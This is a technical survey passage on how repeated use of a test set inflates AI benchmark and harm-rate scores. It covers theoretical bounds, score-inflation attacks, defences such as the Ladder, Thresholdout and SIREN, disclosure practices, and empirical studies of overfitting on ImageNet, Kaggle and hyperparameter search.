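The attacks are less effective when each question has many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues study tests with m classes, for which a random guess is right with probability 1/m. They start from an attacker who knows nothing about the correct labels and show that k trials can raise the measured accuracy above 1/m by at most about

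max( √(k/(mn)), k/n )

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the larger one until k reaches about n/m. In that range the number of trials needed for a given inflation grows in proportion to the number of classes. The bound holds even for an attacker who has the test questions without their answers.

Their own efficient attack reached only √(k/(m²n)), which left open whether the number of trials needed for a given amount of overfitting grows with m or with m². Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, settled this with an attack that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With one trial, the attacker submits "class 1" for every question, keeps that answer if the score is at least 1/m, and otherwise switches to "class 2" throughout. The number of questions whose answer is class 1 varies by about √(n/m)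 from one draw to another, and the attacker gains part of that variation. With more trials, the attacker divides the questions into groups and does much the same in each group. The attacker fixes all the trial submissions in advance, and only the final answer depends on the scores, so letting later submissions depend on earlier scores would not improve the rate.

Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test pictures and 1,000 classes. The attacker started from a standard model that was about 75% accurate, focused on the pictures it was least confident about, and considered only its top few guesses for each. With 5,000 trials, the best attack inflated the accuracy by about 3 points. On a test of the same size with only two classes, a vote among 5,000 coin-flipping models, using their test scores, would gain 10 points over chance.

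Most safety graders mark a reply as either harmful or harmless, so a harm rate lacks the protection against overfitting that many classes provide, though easy prompts may also offer some protection. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of questions that are hard to classify once the attacker has used all available knowledge. Suppose a moderation classifier is certain to be right on 900 of 1,000 prompts and can only guess on the other 100. A vote of 100 coin-flippers restricted to those 100 prompts raises the accuracy there from 50% to 79%, which adds 2.9 points to the overall score. This is less than the 10 points added in the pure coin-flipping case, but it would still reorder many leaderboards.

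### Statistical and computational limits

The attacks described so far exploit scores that are averages over the test set. An evaluator could instead alter the scores before reporting them, for example by adding random noise, and theorists have studied how much any such method can achieve. In this work, a statistical query is a yes-or-no property of a data point, such as "this model's reply to the prompt is harmful", and the correct answer is the share of the population that has the property. The method has n samples and must answer every query to within a small fixed error, even though each query may depend on all the earlier answers.

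If the queries are fixed in advance, plain averages over the sample are accurate for a number of queries that grows exponentially with the sample size n. If the queries are adaptive, plain averages fail once the number of queries k is on the order of n, because √(k/n) is then no longer small. This limit is statistical and comes from the information in the answers, so more computing power would not help the evaluator.

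Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that other methods do much better. Adding independent noise to each answer allows a number of adaptive queries that grows roughly with n², and it takes little computation. A more elaborate method can answer exponentially many queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points. With d binary attributes there are 2ᵈ possible points, which is too many to compute over for data as varied as text.

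Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method, known or unknown, can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries from n samples, provided that one-way functions exist. Most of modern cryptography assumes that these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n², which nearly matches what adding noise achieves.

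Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not the sample. Its queries work like the hidden watermarks that film companies use to trace pirated copies. Any method that answers them accurately must rely on its sample, and the pattern of its answers gradually reveals which data points the sample contains. Encryption prevents the method from learning how a query behaves on other data points. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one data point per round, using roughly n² queries each time, until only a constant number remain unknown. The analyst can then easily ask a query on which the sample misrepresents the population.

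This limit is computational, because a method with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. Both papers also prove a statistical version that needs no cryptographic assumption. In Steinke and Ullman's version, when the number of attributes d is on the order of n², no method, however much computing power it has, can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries.

| Method of answering | Adaptive queries it can answer from n samples | Kind of limit |
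|---|---|---|
| Exact averages | Order of n | Statistical |
| Any efficient method | About n² | Computational |
| Unlimited computation, few attributes | Exponentially many in n/√d | Statistical |
| Unlimited computation, about n² attributes | About n² | Statistical |

These theorems ignore constant factors, so they do not show that adding noise could keep a benchmark of 1,000 prompts accurate over a million trials. They also assume the worst possible analyst, who knows the population and designs each query to expose the sample, which hardly describes a team trying to lower its harm rate. And they require an accurate answer to every query. Blum and Hardt avoid the computational limit by requiring accuracy only about the best model submitted so far. Their leaderboard reveals a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best.

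## Which procedures keep a guarantee when a test set is used many times?

The simplest procedure is to hold back a second set of prompts until the end. The developer runs any number of trials on a development set, then freezes the model along with its instructions and filters. After that, an evaluator runs the frozen model once on the held-back prompts. Because these prompts played no part in development, the model does not depend on them, and Hoeffding's inequality for a single model applies again, however the developer used the development set.

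### How many prompts a fresh final set saves

Solving the usual margin formula for the number of prompts gives

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and N is the number of different models the developer could have published, depending on the results on these n prompts. For a margin of 2 points, t is 0.02 and the denominator is 0.0008. A frozen model has N = 1, so it needs ln(40)/0.0008 prompts, or about 4,600.

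| Use of the test set | ln(2N/δ) | Prompts needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen model, tested once | 3.7 | 4,600 |
| Ten frozen finalists | 6.0 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 candidates fixed in advance | 10.6 | 13,200 |
| 1,000 trials with one bit of feedback each | 696.8 | 871,000 |
| 1,000 trials with exact scores | 16,868 | 21 million |

In the row with one bit per trial, 1,000 trials can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different histories of results, and each history leads to one published model, so N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A developer who wants to run 1,000 such trials can collect 871,000 prompts and use them for every trial, or run the trials on a development set of any size and hold back 4,600 prompts for one final test. A small development set makes it harder to find a good model, but it does not weaken the guarantee for the model selected.

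Holding prompts back also gives a smaller margin when there are few prompts. A developer with only 1,000 prompts could use 500 for development and 500 for the final test, for a final margin of ±6.1 points. Running 100 trials on all 1,000 prompts, with one bit of feedback per trial, would give ±19.1 points, counting only the 2¹⁰⁰ models that the developer could end up publishing.

These numbers are valid for every harm rate. If the true rate is near 5%, only about 460 prompts are needed for a margin of ±2 points on a frozen model, using the bell-curve approximation.

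If a model fails the final test and the developer changes it in response, the next version depends on the final prompts, so they are no longer a fresh test. An evaluator can allow for this in advance by limiting the number of attempts. The 7,500 prompts that the table lists for ten finalists are enough if the developer makes at most ten attempts, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Without such a limit, every release needs new prompts, and good safety prompts are expensive to write and grade. The other procedures are meant to let evaluators reuse one hidden set more times by restricting what developers learn from it.

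### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm, the Ladder, for competitions in which many people submit models to one hidden test set over months. For a harm rate, it works as follows:

1. Choose a step size η and start with no score on the board.
2. When a model arrives, compute its harm rate on the hidden prompts.
3. If this rate is more than η below the score on the board, replace the score with the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave the board as it is.
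4. Show the developer the score on the board.

Suppose η is 5 points and the board shows 20%. If a model has a measured rate of 17%, its developer still sees 20%. If the measured rate is 14%, the board changes to 15%.

The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories, as in the tree argument. Most trials leave the board unchanged, so a history is fully described by the trials at which the score fell and the new value each time. Since every fall is at least about η and the score starts no higher than 100%, there can be only about 1/η falls. Blum and Hardt show that

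B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits are enough to identify any model in the tree after k trials. With 1,000 trials and a step of 10 points, B is about 183. One bit of feedback per trial would take 1,000 bits, and exact scores on 1,000 prompts about 10,000.

The total error has two parts. The union bound over 2ᴮ models gives a margin of roughly √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), which shrinks as the step gets larger. Rounding and ignored improvements add an error of up to η, which grows with the step. The best choice makes the two about equal, so that η³ is of order log(kn)/n, and the error of the Ladder is then of order

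(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The error bound depends on the number of trials only through a logarithm, even if developers adapt to everything they see. With 1,000 prompts and a step of 10 points, the bound is ±36 points after 1,000 trials and ±43 after a million. Because the bound shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of prompts, halving it takes about eight times as many prompts, compared with four times for a fixed list of models.

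The Ladder's bound requires many prompts when the margin is small. By the same calculation, a margin of ±2 points after 1,000 trials requires about 5.7 million prompts, compared with 871,000 if each trial returns one bit. The Ladder's bound is better when there are many more trials. For a million trials, it requires about 8.7 million prompts, compared with 866 million if each trial returns one bit.

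Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't require choosing a step size and changes the score only when the improvement is statistically significant. It showed only a small bias under their majority-vote attack. On the real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method, with no statistically significant differences.

The Ladder estimates the lowest true risk among the models submitted so far. It gives no estimate for a model that fails to beat the record. On a safety benchmark, a model that refuses every request has a harm rate of 0%, so the board never changes again once someone submits it. The developer would presumably release a more helpful model with a somewhat higher harm rate, and the board would contain no information about that model.

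In a competition with several teams, the organisers can run one Ladder per team, provided nobody enters under several names. They can also run one per leaderboard rank, which does not need that assumption.

### The reusable holdout

A developer usually has plenty of prompts to experiment on and wants the hidden set mainly to check that the results carry over. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe a method for this situation called Thresholdout. The developer has unrestricted access to an open set, and an algorithm controls all access to the hidden set, or holdout. For each model the developer submits, the algorithm compares the average loss on the two sets:

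- If the averages differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the average on the open set, which the developer already knows.
- If they differ by more, it returns the average on the hidden set with fresh noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose model is harmful on 3% of the open prompts and 5% of the hidden ones would usually get the answer 3%. If the model were harmful on 12% of the hidden prompts, the answer would be around 12%, and the developer would have one unit less of the budget left. Both answers are close to the hidden average, but the first reveals almost nothing about the hidden prompts.

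For m submissions, an error of at most τ and a budget of B, the hidden set must have size n of order (ln m)/τ² times roughly √B. The number of submissions can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number of times the open set gives a misleading score stays well below n². The open set can be any data, but a developer whose open prompts are easier than the hidden ones would repeatedly exceed the threshold and use up the budget without any overfitting.

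Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 random attributes and coin-toss labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst had an open set and a hidden set, each with 10,000 points. From the 500 attributes most correlated with the labels in the open set, the analyst kept those whose correlation held up in the hidden set and combined them into a classifier. When the analyst used the hidden set in the ordinary way, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the hidden set, and the reported accuracy was at most about 4 points off. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and a different kind of noise, so they show that the method can work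 in practice but do not test the guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues also propose a variant, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set without adding noise. Its guarantee depends on the number of possible sequences of answers. If a developer makes 1,000 checks and the evaluator stops after the tenth failure, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible sequences instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the number of prompts needed for a guarantee of ±2 points falls from 871,000 to about 72,000. An evaluator could run such a scheme with only a log and a stopping rule.

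### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The noise in Thresholdout comes from differential privacy, a technique that computer scientists developed to publish statistics about a database without exposing any individual in it. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any single entry changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Reporting exact scores is not private for any ε, because if changing one reply moves the harm rate from 5.0% to 5.1%, the probability of reporting 5.1% rises from 0 to 1.

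To see why this prevents overfitting, suppose a developer arrives at a model f̂ through a private procedure. Take one of the test prompts and swap it for a fresh one before development starts. By the definition, each possible published model keeps nearly the same probability as before. But the prompt that was taken out is now a new prompt as far as the model is concerned. The model's average loss on a prompt it was tested on can therefore differ from its average loss on a new prompt by a factor of at most e^ε:

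E[R(f̂)] ≤ e^ε · E[R̂(f̂)]

With ε = 0.1 and an average measured harm rate of 5%, the average true rate is at most 5.5%. To overfit, a developer has to learn details of particular prompts, and the noise hides those details.

This argument covers only averages. For a guarantee that nearly always holds, Dwork and colleagues prove that

P(|R̂(f̂) − R(f̂)| > ε) ≤ 6 · exp(−ε²n)

The developer does not need to cooperate, because anything computed from private answers is also private. Privacy losses add up over many answers, so Thresholdout needs a budget. Most answers use very little of it, because the amount used depends mainly on how often the difference exceeds the threshold.

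The protection requires large test sets. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.069, the inequality gives 95% confidence that the final model's score is within 6.9 points of its true risk. Making one score private requires noise with a typical size of 1/(nε). If ten scores split the privacy allowance equally, each is typically off by 14 points, which would make them nearly useless for choosing between models. With 100,000 prompts, the margin falls to 0.7 points and the typical noise to 1.4. Counting the possible histories of ten exact scores gives a margin of ±19.1 points with 1,000 prompts and ±2.4 with 100,000.

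*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds noise to the Ladder algorithm, both when it compares a new score with the record and when it releases a score. This reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to about n^(−2/5), where n is the number of prompts, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many prompts instead of eight. Hardt also proves that no algorithm can improve on n^(−1/3) if its released scores stay close to the measured ones, as the original Ladder's do. An attack based on that proof caused a large bias in the Ladder but failed against the noisy version. It is still not known whether any method can reach n^(−1/2), the rate for a list of models fixed in advance.

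### When many models can be best in turn

The Ladder works because a single score can improve only a limited number of times. But most developers care about several criteria, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and different users weight them differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study a leaderboard that must report the best value so far under any weighting a user asks for.

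An evaluator cannot ignore a model that loses under the current weighting of harmfulness and unhelpfulness, because it may win under the next one. Suppose model A is harmful on 10% of prompts and unhelpful on 90%, model B is harmful on 40% and unhelpful on 40%, and model C is harmful on 90% and unhelpful on 10%. If they are tested in that order, B beats A under equal weights, with an average of 40% against 50%, and C then beats both for a user who cares only about helpfulness. Each model has been the best at some point, although none improved on an earlier model on both measures.

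Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest possible sequence of this kind the frontier capacity. Each model in the sequence must beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. The capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria d, and it determines how large the test set must be. For a fixed accuracy and k submissions:

- If d stays fixed as k grows, the required number of prompts is of order log k, as for a single score.
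- If d is at least a constant times log k, it is of order √k.

With only two criteria, harmlessness and helpfulness, the growth remains logarithmic, though with a larger constant. The theorem does not specify the constants, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether five or ten criteria are too many for 1,000 submissions.

The proof of the √k limit shows how an attacker can use the leaderboard to answer arbitrary questions about the hidden prompts. The attacker prepares a long series of models, each clearly best under its own weighting, and adds to each a small change in loss that depends on the question. Because the new model is best under the requested weighting, the leaderboard has to report its value, from which the attacker can work out the answer. Known limits on adaptive queries therefore apply to the leaderboard. The result holds even if the leaderboard reveals only the name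 of an approximately best model, and even if all the weightings are fixed before the test.

Allouah and Duchi match this limit with the Frontier Ladder, which publishes a noisy set of results for a model only if the model clearly improves on the earlier ones under some weighting. An evaluator can also restrict users to comparing models on one criterion at a time. With a margin of 10 points, at most 21 models can then be best in turn for two criteria, and 101 for ten. If users may weight the criteria freely, the general upper limit is 121 models for two criteria and about 26 billion for ten. The restriction makes the benchmark easier to reuse, but users who care about a mixture of criteria get no guaranteed answer.

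Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into a part for planning the attack, a part that the leaderboard used again and again, and a held-out part for checking the outcome. The attack had four steps:

1. On the planning part, choose two language models that tend to fail on different questions.
2. Submit thousands of routers, each of which uses a random rule to decide which of the two models answers each question.
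3. Keep the routers that the leaderboard's feedback shows to have done well.
4. Submit a final router that follows the majority of those kept.

Only the final router depends on the feedback, as in the vote of coin-flippers. The attackers made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. They repeated the experiment 250 times with different splits. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard released a result only when a router set a new record for the overall score. Under Pareto feedback, it released a router's results on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

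| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

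The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published score and the best score on the held-out part. The table gives its 90th percentile over the 250 runs, so a typical run had a smaller gap. A false winner is a final router that comes first against the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part. No final router came first on the held-out part.

Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. On HELM Lite, the gap was still 2 points when scalar feedback released, on average, fewer than one router per hundred runs. Pareto feedback released about 13,000 routers per run on the same benchmark, and this extra information explains why nearly every attack succeeded.

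Requiring a minimum improvement reduces false winners, but less when there are several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum of half a point reduced false winners to 8.4% under scalar feedback but only to 66.8% under Pareto feedback. Larger minimums reduced them further, but eventually made the published scores less accurate by holding back real improvements.

These are deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Answering this would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh data. Real models may also take turns being best far less often than the theory allows. Still, a safety benchmark that publishes separate results for a dozen kinds of harm gives developers more to overfit to than one with a single rate.

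### Reporting a result after the search has ended

Automated tools now search for better prompts and programs around a fixed language model, often by testing many candidates on benchmark questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the natural quantity to report is the expected performance of the whole procedure, rather than the performance of one particular winner. Expected performance here means how well the procedure's result would do on new questions, on average, if someone ran the same search again with the same budget and deployed that result.

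Their protocol, SIREN, starts when the search is over. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of questions that the search did not use. SIREN then does the following:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
3. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
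4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN computes a confidence interval by giving each question a random weight and recalculating how the estimate would vary, without rerunning the search. The calculation includes each question's effect on both the choice of weights and the final score. Like the bootstrap correction that Xu and colleagues apply to leaderboards, it accounts for selection as well as sampling noise.

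The weights define what SIREN estimates. In the experiments, a candidate with score s, between 0 and 1, got a weight proportional to e^s, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best gets a weight of 10.9%, compared with 10% if all were weighted equally. SIREN therefore estimates the performance of a rule that deploys a candidate almost at random from the shortlist, while most developers would deploy the one with the highest score.

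Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol on mathematics and law questions with eleven language models and two search tools. Measured against SIREN's target, the winner's score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points too high, depending on the subject and the tool, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. When they instead compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own deployment rule, the typical errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, so most of SIREN's advantage in the first comparison came from the choice of target.

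The guarantee also holds under narrower conditions than Hoeffding's inequality. It is conditional on the completed search and the shortlist, so it does not cover what another run of the search would have found. It is asymptotic, so the intervals reach their stated confidence only as the pool grows. It requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. If the rule always picks the winner, a single question can reverse a near-tie. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time under that rule, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

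SIREN also requires fresh questions, so it does not make an old test set safe to reuse. A regulator who wants to know about the deployed model can use those questions more directly, by scoring every finalist on them and applying the union bound. With ten finalists and 1,000 fresh questions, this gives ±5.5 points for whichever model the developer publishes.

### What a developer must record and publish

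All of these guarantees depend on facts that a score does not reveal. Suppose a developer reports a harm rate of 5% on 1,000 prompts. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on the true rate depends on how the developer used them:

| What the developer discloses | Upper limit on the true harm rate |
|---|---|
| Model frozen before one test on fresh prompts | 9.3% |
| Best of 50 checkpoints fixed in advance | 11.2% |
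| Up to 100 trials, pass or fail only, stopping at the first pass | 11.4% |
| 100 trials with one bit of feedback each | 24.1% |
| 100 trials with exact scores | 63.9% |
| Nothing about earlier trials | No limit below 100% |

Developers first need to record the number of trials, including abandoned models, changes to instructions or thresholds, and every candidate in an automated search. They also need to record what each trial revealed and to whom. An engineer who reads the model's replies to the test prompts has seen prompt-by-prompt results, even if the official log shows only that the model passed. A stopping rule counts only if the developer wrote it down before the first trial, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer had planned to stop at that point or stopped because the results were favorable.

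For a final test, the developer should publish the dates when it froze the model and when anyone involved in development first had access to the final prompts or their results. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the frozen files, a short code that changes if any file changes, would let an auditor check that the tested model is the released one. The developer should also state whether the final set had been used before and, if so, how many earlier models the evaluator had tested on it. The rest of the record is less important when the final set is fresh, because the margin of error then does not depend on an honest count of the trials on the development set.

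Official guidance on evaluation is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The announcement does not list trial counts, feedback or freeze dates among the practices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers running evaluations, tracking the results, and experiments to elicit a model's capabilities. If those experiments use the test prompts, they should be counted as trials too.

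The evaluator can also keep the test data to itself. In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) describes these as independent evaluations on blind datasets. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it is not a general test of harmful behaviour.

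Hiding the test prompts prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still carry out the majority-vote attack using only scores. An evaluation programme with hidden prompts keeps its guarantee if it limits how many models each developer may submit and how much it reveals about each one. Because the evaluator receives every submission and returns every result, it can keep a record of them without relying on the developer.

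## How much overfitting has repeated testing caused in practice?

Most machine learning researchers have never used a Ladder or a noisy holdout. They ran thousands of models on the same public test sets, saw the exact scores and copied whatever worked. According to the worst-case theory, this could have made the scores meaningless. Two studies published in 2019 found little overfitting, but later studies of automated search, where a program runs the trials, have found more.

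### New test sets for old benchmarks

If researchers have overfitted to a test set, their models should do worse on fresh data from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using two image benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost a decade. They gathered 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

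A drop of this kind has three possible parts. Write A for a model's true accuracy on the old population of pictures and A′ for its true accuracy on the new one, with hats for the measured values:

Â − Â′ = (Â − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − Â′)

The first bracketed term is overfitting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error on the new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, far too small to explain the ImageNet result.

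Recht and colleagues compared models from across a decade of research to distinguish overfitting from a change in the pictures. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so under heavy overfitting their gains on the old test set should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with a larger gain on the new one, about 1.69 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method from before modern networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

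Differences in the pictures explain much of the drop. ImageNet's creators had asked online workers to pick out the pictures that matched a label, and Recht and colleagues repeated this step to build three new test sets. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on pictures matched to the old ones by the share of workers who picked them, 3.2 points below on pictures picked by at least 70% of workers, and 2.1 points above on the most-picked pictures for each label. All three sets came from the same source and had correct labels.

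Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that even the matched set was biased. Ten or so workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear a picture is, so a picture may seem as clear as the originals by luck, just as a model may top a leaderboard by luck. After they remeasured the shares and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

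Recht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing old and new models cannot detect overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. But Arora and Zhang point out that scores dropped by a similar amount for models from before ImageNet existed, which nobody could have tuned to its test set. Settling the question would require new images from exactly the same population as the original test set, and nobody had set any aside.

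### 120 Kaggle competitions

On the competition platform Kaggle, participants submit predictions for a whole test set but see their score on only the public part of it until the deadline. Kaggle then reveals the scores on the private part. Since Kaggle normally divides the test set at random, both parts come from the same population, and the difference between the two scores comes from overfitting and sampling error.

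Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions that measured accuracy, the average difference was within about two points and was positive about as often as negative. The other five had larger differences but also obvious defects. One was not split randomly, one had about 4,000 test items from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples.

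An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth by public score. The differences varied more there but were still small, typically around one point. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and accuracies near 55%, the public scores of the top tenth were about a point too high. The public part had 59,657 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points. If all the submissions had been equally good and independent, selection alone would have made the top tenth look about 0.4 points too good. The rest must come from adaptation to the public scores or from a split that was not quite random.

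These effects are far smaller than the theory allows. The largest accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. For that many exact scores, the tree bound gives a margin of ±94 points. The majority vote of coin-flippers would have gained 12 points on a two-class test of that size. In the actual competition, public and private scores were almost identical.

Some overfitting did occur. A more sensitive test found more differences than chance would produce in most of the four competitions studied most closely, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, though they say a firm recommendation needs more evidence.

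### Why was there so little overfitting?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be partly true. One is that the models were similar. As described earlier, the agreement between ImageNet classifiers reduces the winner's curse for a fixed list by roughly a third. That is far from enough to turn a bound of 94 points into an effect of less than one. Kaggle participants used many different kinds of model and overfitted just as little.

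Another explanation is that researchers follow the Ladder without knowing it, because they build only on results that clearly beat the previous best. Suppose they had tested 10,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and reacted only to improvements of at least four points. The Ladder's bound would then be about ±10 points, which is useful but much larger than any overfitting measured so far. In practice, researchers also react to much smaller improvements. The best and fourth-best ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested were 0.4 points apart.

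Feldman and colleagues proved that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit, which could help explain why models overfit ImageNet so little, since it has 1,000 classes. But 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally applied to problems with two classes, and their results looked similar, so the number of possible answers cannot be the main reason for the small amount of overfitting there.

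### Developers with short memories

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, suggest that people overfit less than the attacks described earlier because they mostly act on recent results, while the attacks weigh all past results equally. Suppose a developer runs 100 trials on 1,000 prompts, learns one bit from each trial, and chooses every new model using only the last ten bits. There are then at most 2¹⁰ possible models at each trial, or about 102,000 across all trials, and the margin is ±8.7 points. If the developer used every past bit, the margin would be ±19.2 points.

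Zrnic and Hardt allow memories to fade gradually. They describe what the developer knows as a state h, which each new answer a updates to ψ(h, a). The next trial may depend on past results only through this state. They call a developer progressive if, for some λ below 1,

‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ · ‖h − h′‖

for any two states h and h′. The influence of an old result then shrinks by a factor of λ with each trial. If λ is 0.5, ten further trials reduce it to about a thousandth. They also assume that the state has finite precision, as a number in a computer does, so a sufficiently old result eventually has no effect at all. The developer therefore behaves almost like one who sees only the last few answers.

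For k trials that each return d numbers, an evaluator can then keep every answer accurate to within an error of order

√( M · d · ln k / n ), where M = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

up to further logarithmic factors. M is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when it is 0.9, and about 458 when it is 0.99. As λ approaches 1 the guarantee fades into the worst case. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for developers with the opposite habit, who form their views early and give less and less weight to new results.

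Arora and Zhang find the hypothesis interesting but object that nobody can test it and that it gives no way to notice overfitting when it happens. The condition also requires more than researchers forgetting old scores. A researcher may have forgotten a score from three years ago but still use code that the score helped to select. That code is part of the state h, and the theorem applies only if its influence fades too.

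### Models with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation is that a successful model usually has a short recipe, so it cannot contain much information about the test set. Besides ResNet-152, they applied their count to DenseNet-264, an image classifier with a measured error of 5.3%. Its description takes 362 to 980 bits, which gives upper limits of 8.1% to 10.4% on its true error. These margins of three to five points are narrower than the Ladder's but wider than the effects seen on Kaggle.

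This explanation predicts that a model whose recipe contains many details about particular test items will overfit, and that one with a simple recipe will not, however many trials came before it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea to research agents, which are language models that repeatedly edit a training script, train a model and request feedback from a validation set. The agent studies below provide some evidence for the prediction.

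### Automated hyperparameter search

Search programs have long chosen hyperparameters, and they use past scores far more systematically than people do. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn studied two kinds of search on 64 data sets. Random search tries settings without regard to earlier scores, so it amounts to picking the best from a fixed list. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of which settings score well and uses it to propose the next ones. The researchers ran each method for 250 trials on each data set and repeated every search 100 times.

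To separate adaptation from selection, the researchers averaged the difference between validation and test accuracy over all models proposed at a given trial, rather than following the best model so far. This average involves no selection, so it should stay near zero throughout random search. If it rises during Bayesian optimisation, the program is proposing models that fit the particular validation examples. It rose significantly on 41 of the 48 classification tasks (25 of 29 with two classes and 16 of 19 with more), but on only 3 of the 16 tasks that required predicting a number.

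The winning models' validation accuracy was on average 3.3 points too high with two classes and 2.9 points too high with more, although the median was 2.3 in both groups. Schröder and colleagues used fixed labels and split each data set into training, validation and test parts, so these gaps come from selection and adaptation, not from a changed population or a weak grader. Adaptation was significantly weaker with more than two classes, as the theory predicts, but this made little difference to the winners' scores.

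One data set, on adult incomes, had 500 validation examples and about 47,000 test examples. The model that Bayesian optimisation finally chose had a validation score 2.2 points too high, while the models proposed in the last trials scored on average 0.8 points too high before any selection. Adaptation to the validation examples therefore seems to account for roughly a third of the gap, and picking the model with the luckiest validation score (the winner's curse) for the rest. By comparison, picking the best of 250 equally good and independent models would have inflated its score by about 4.5 points.

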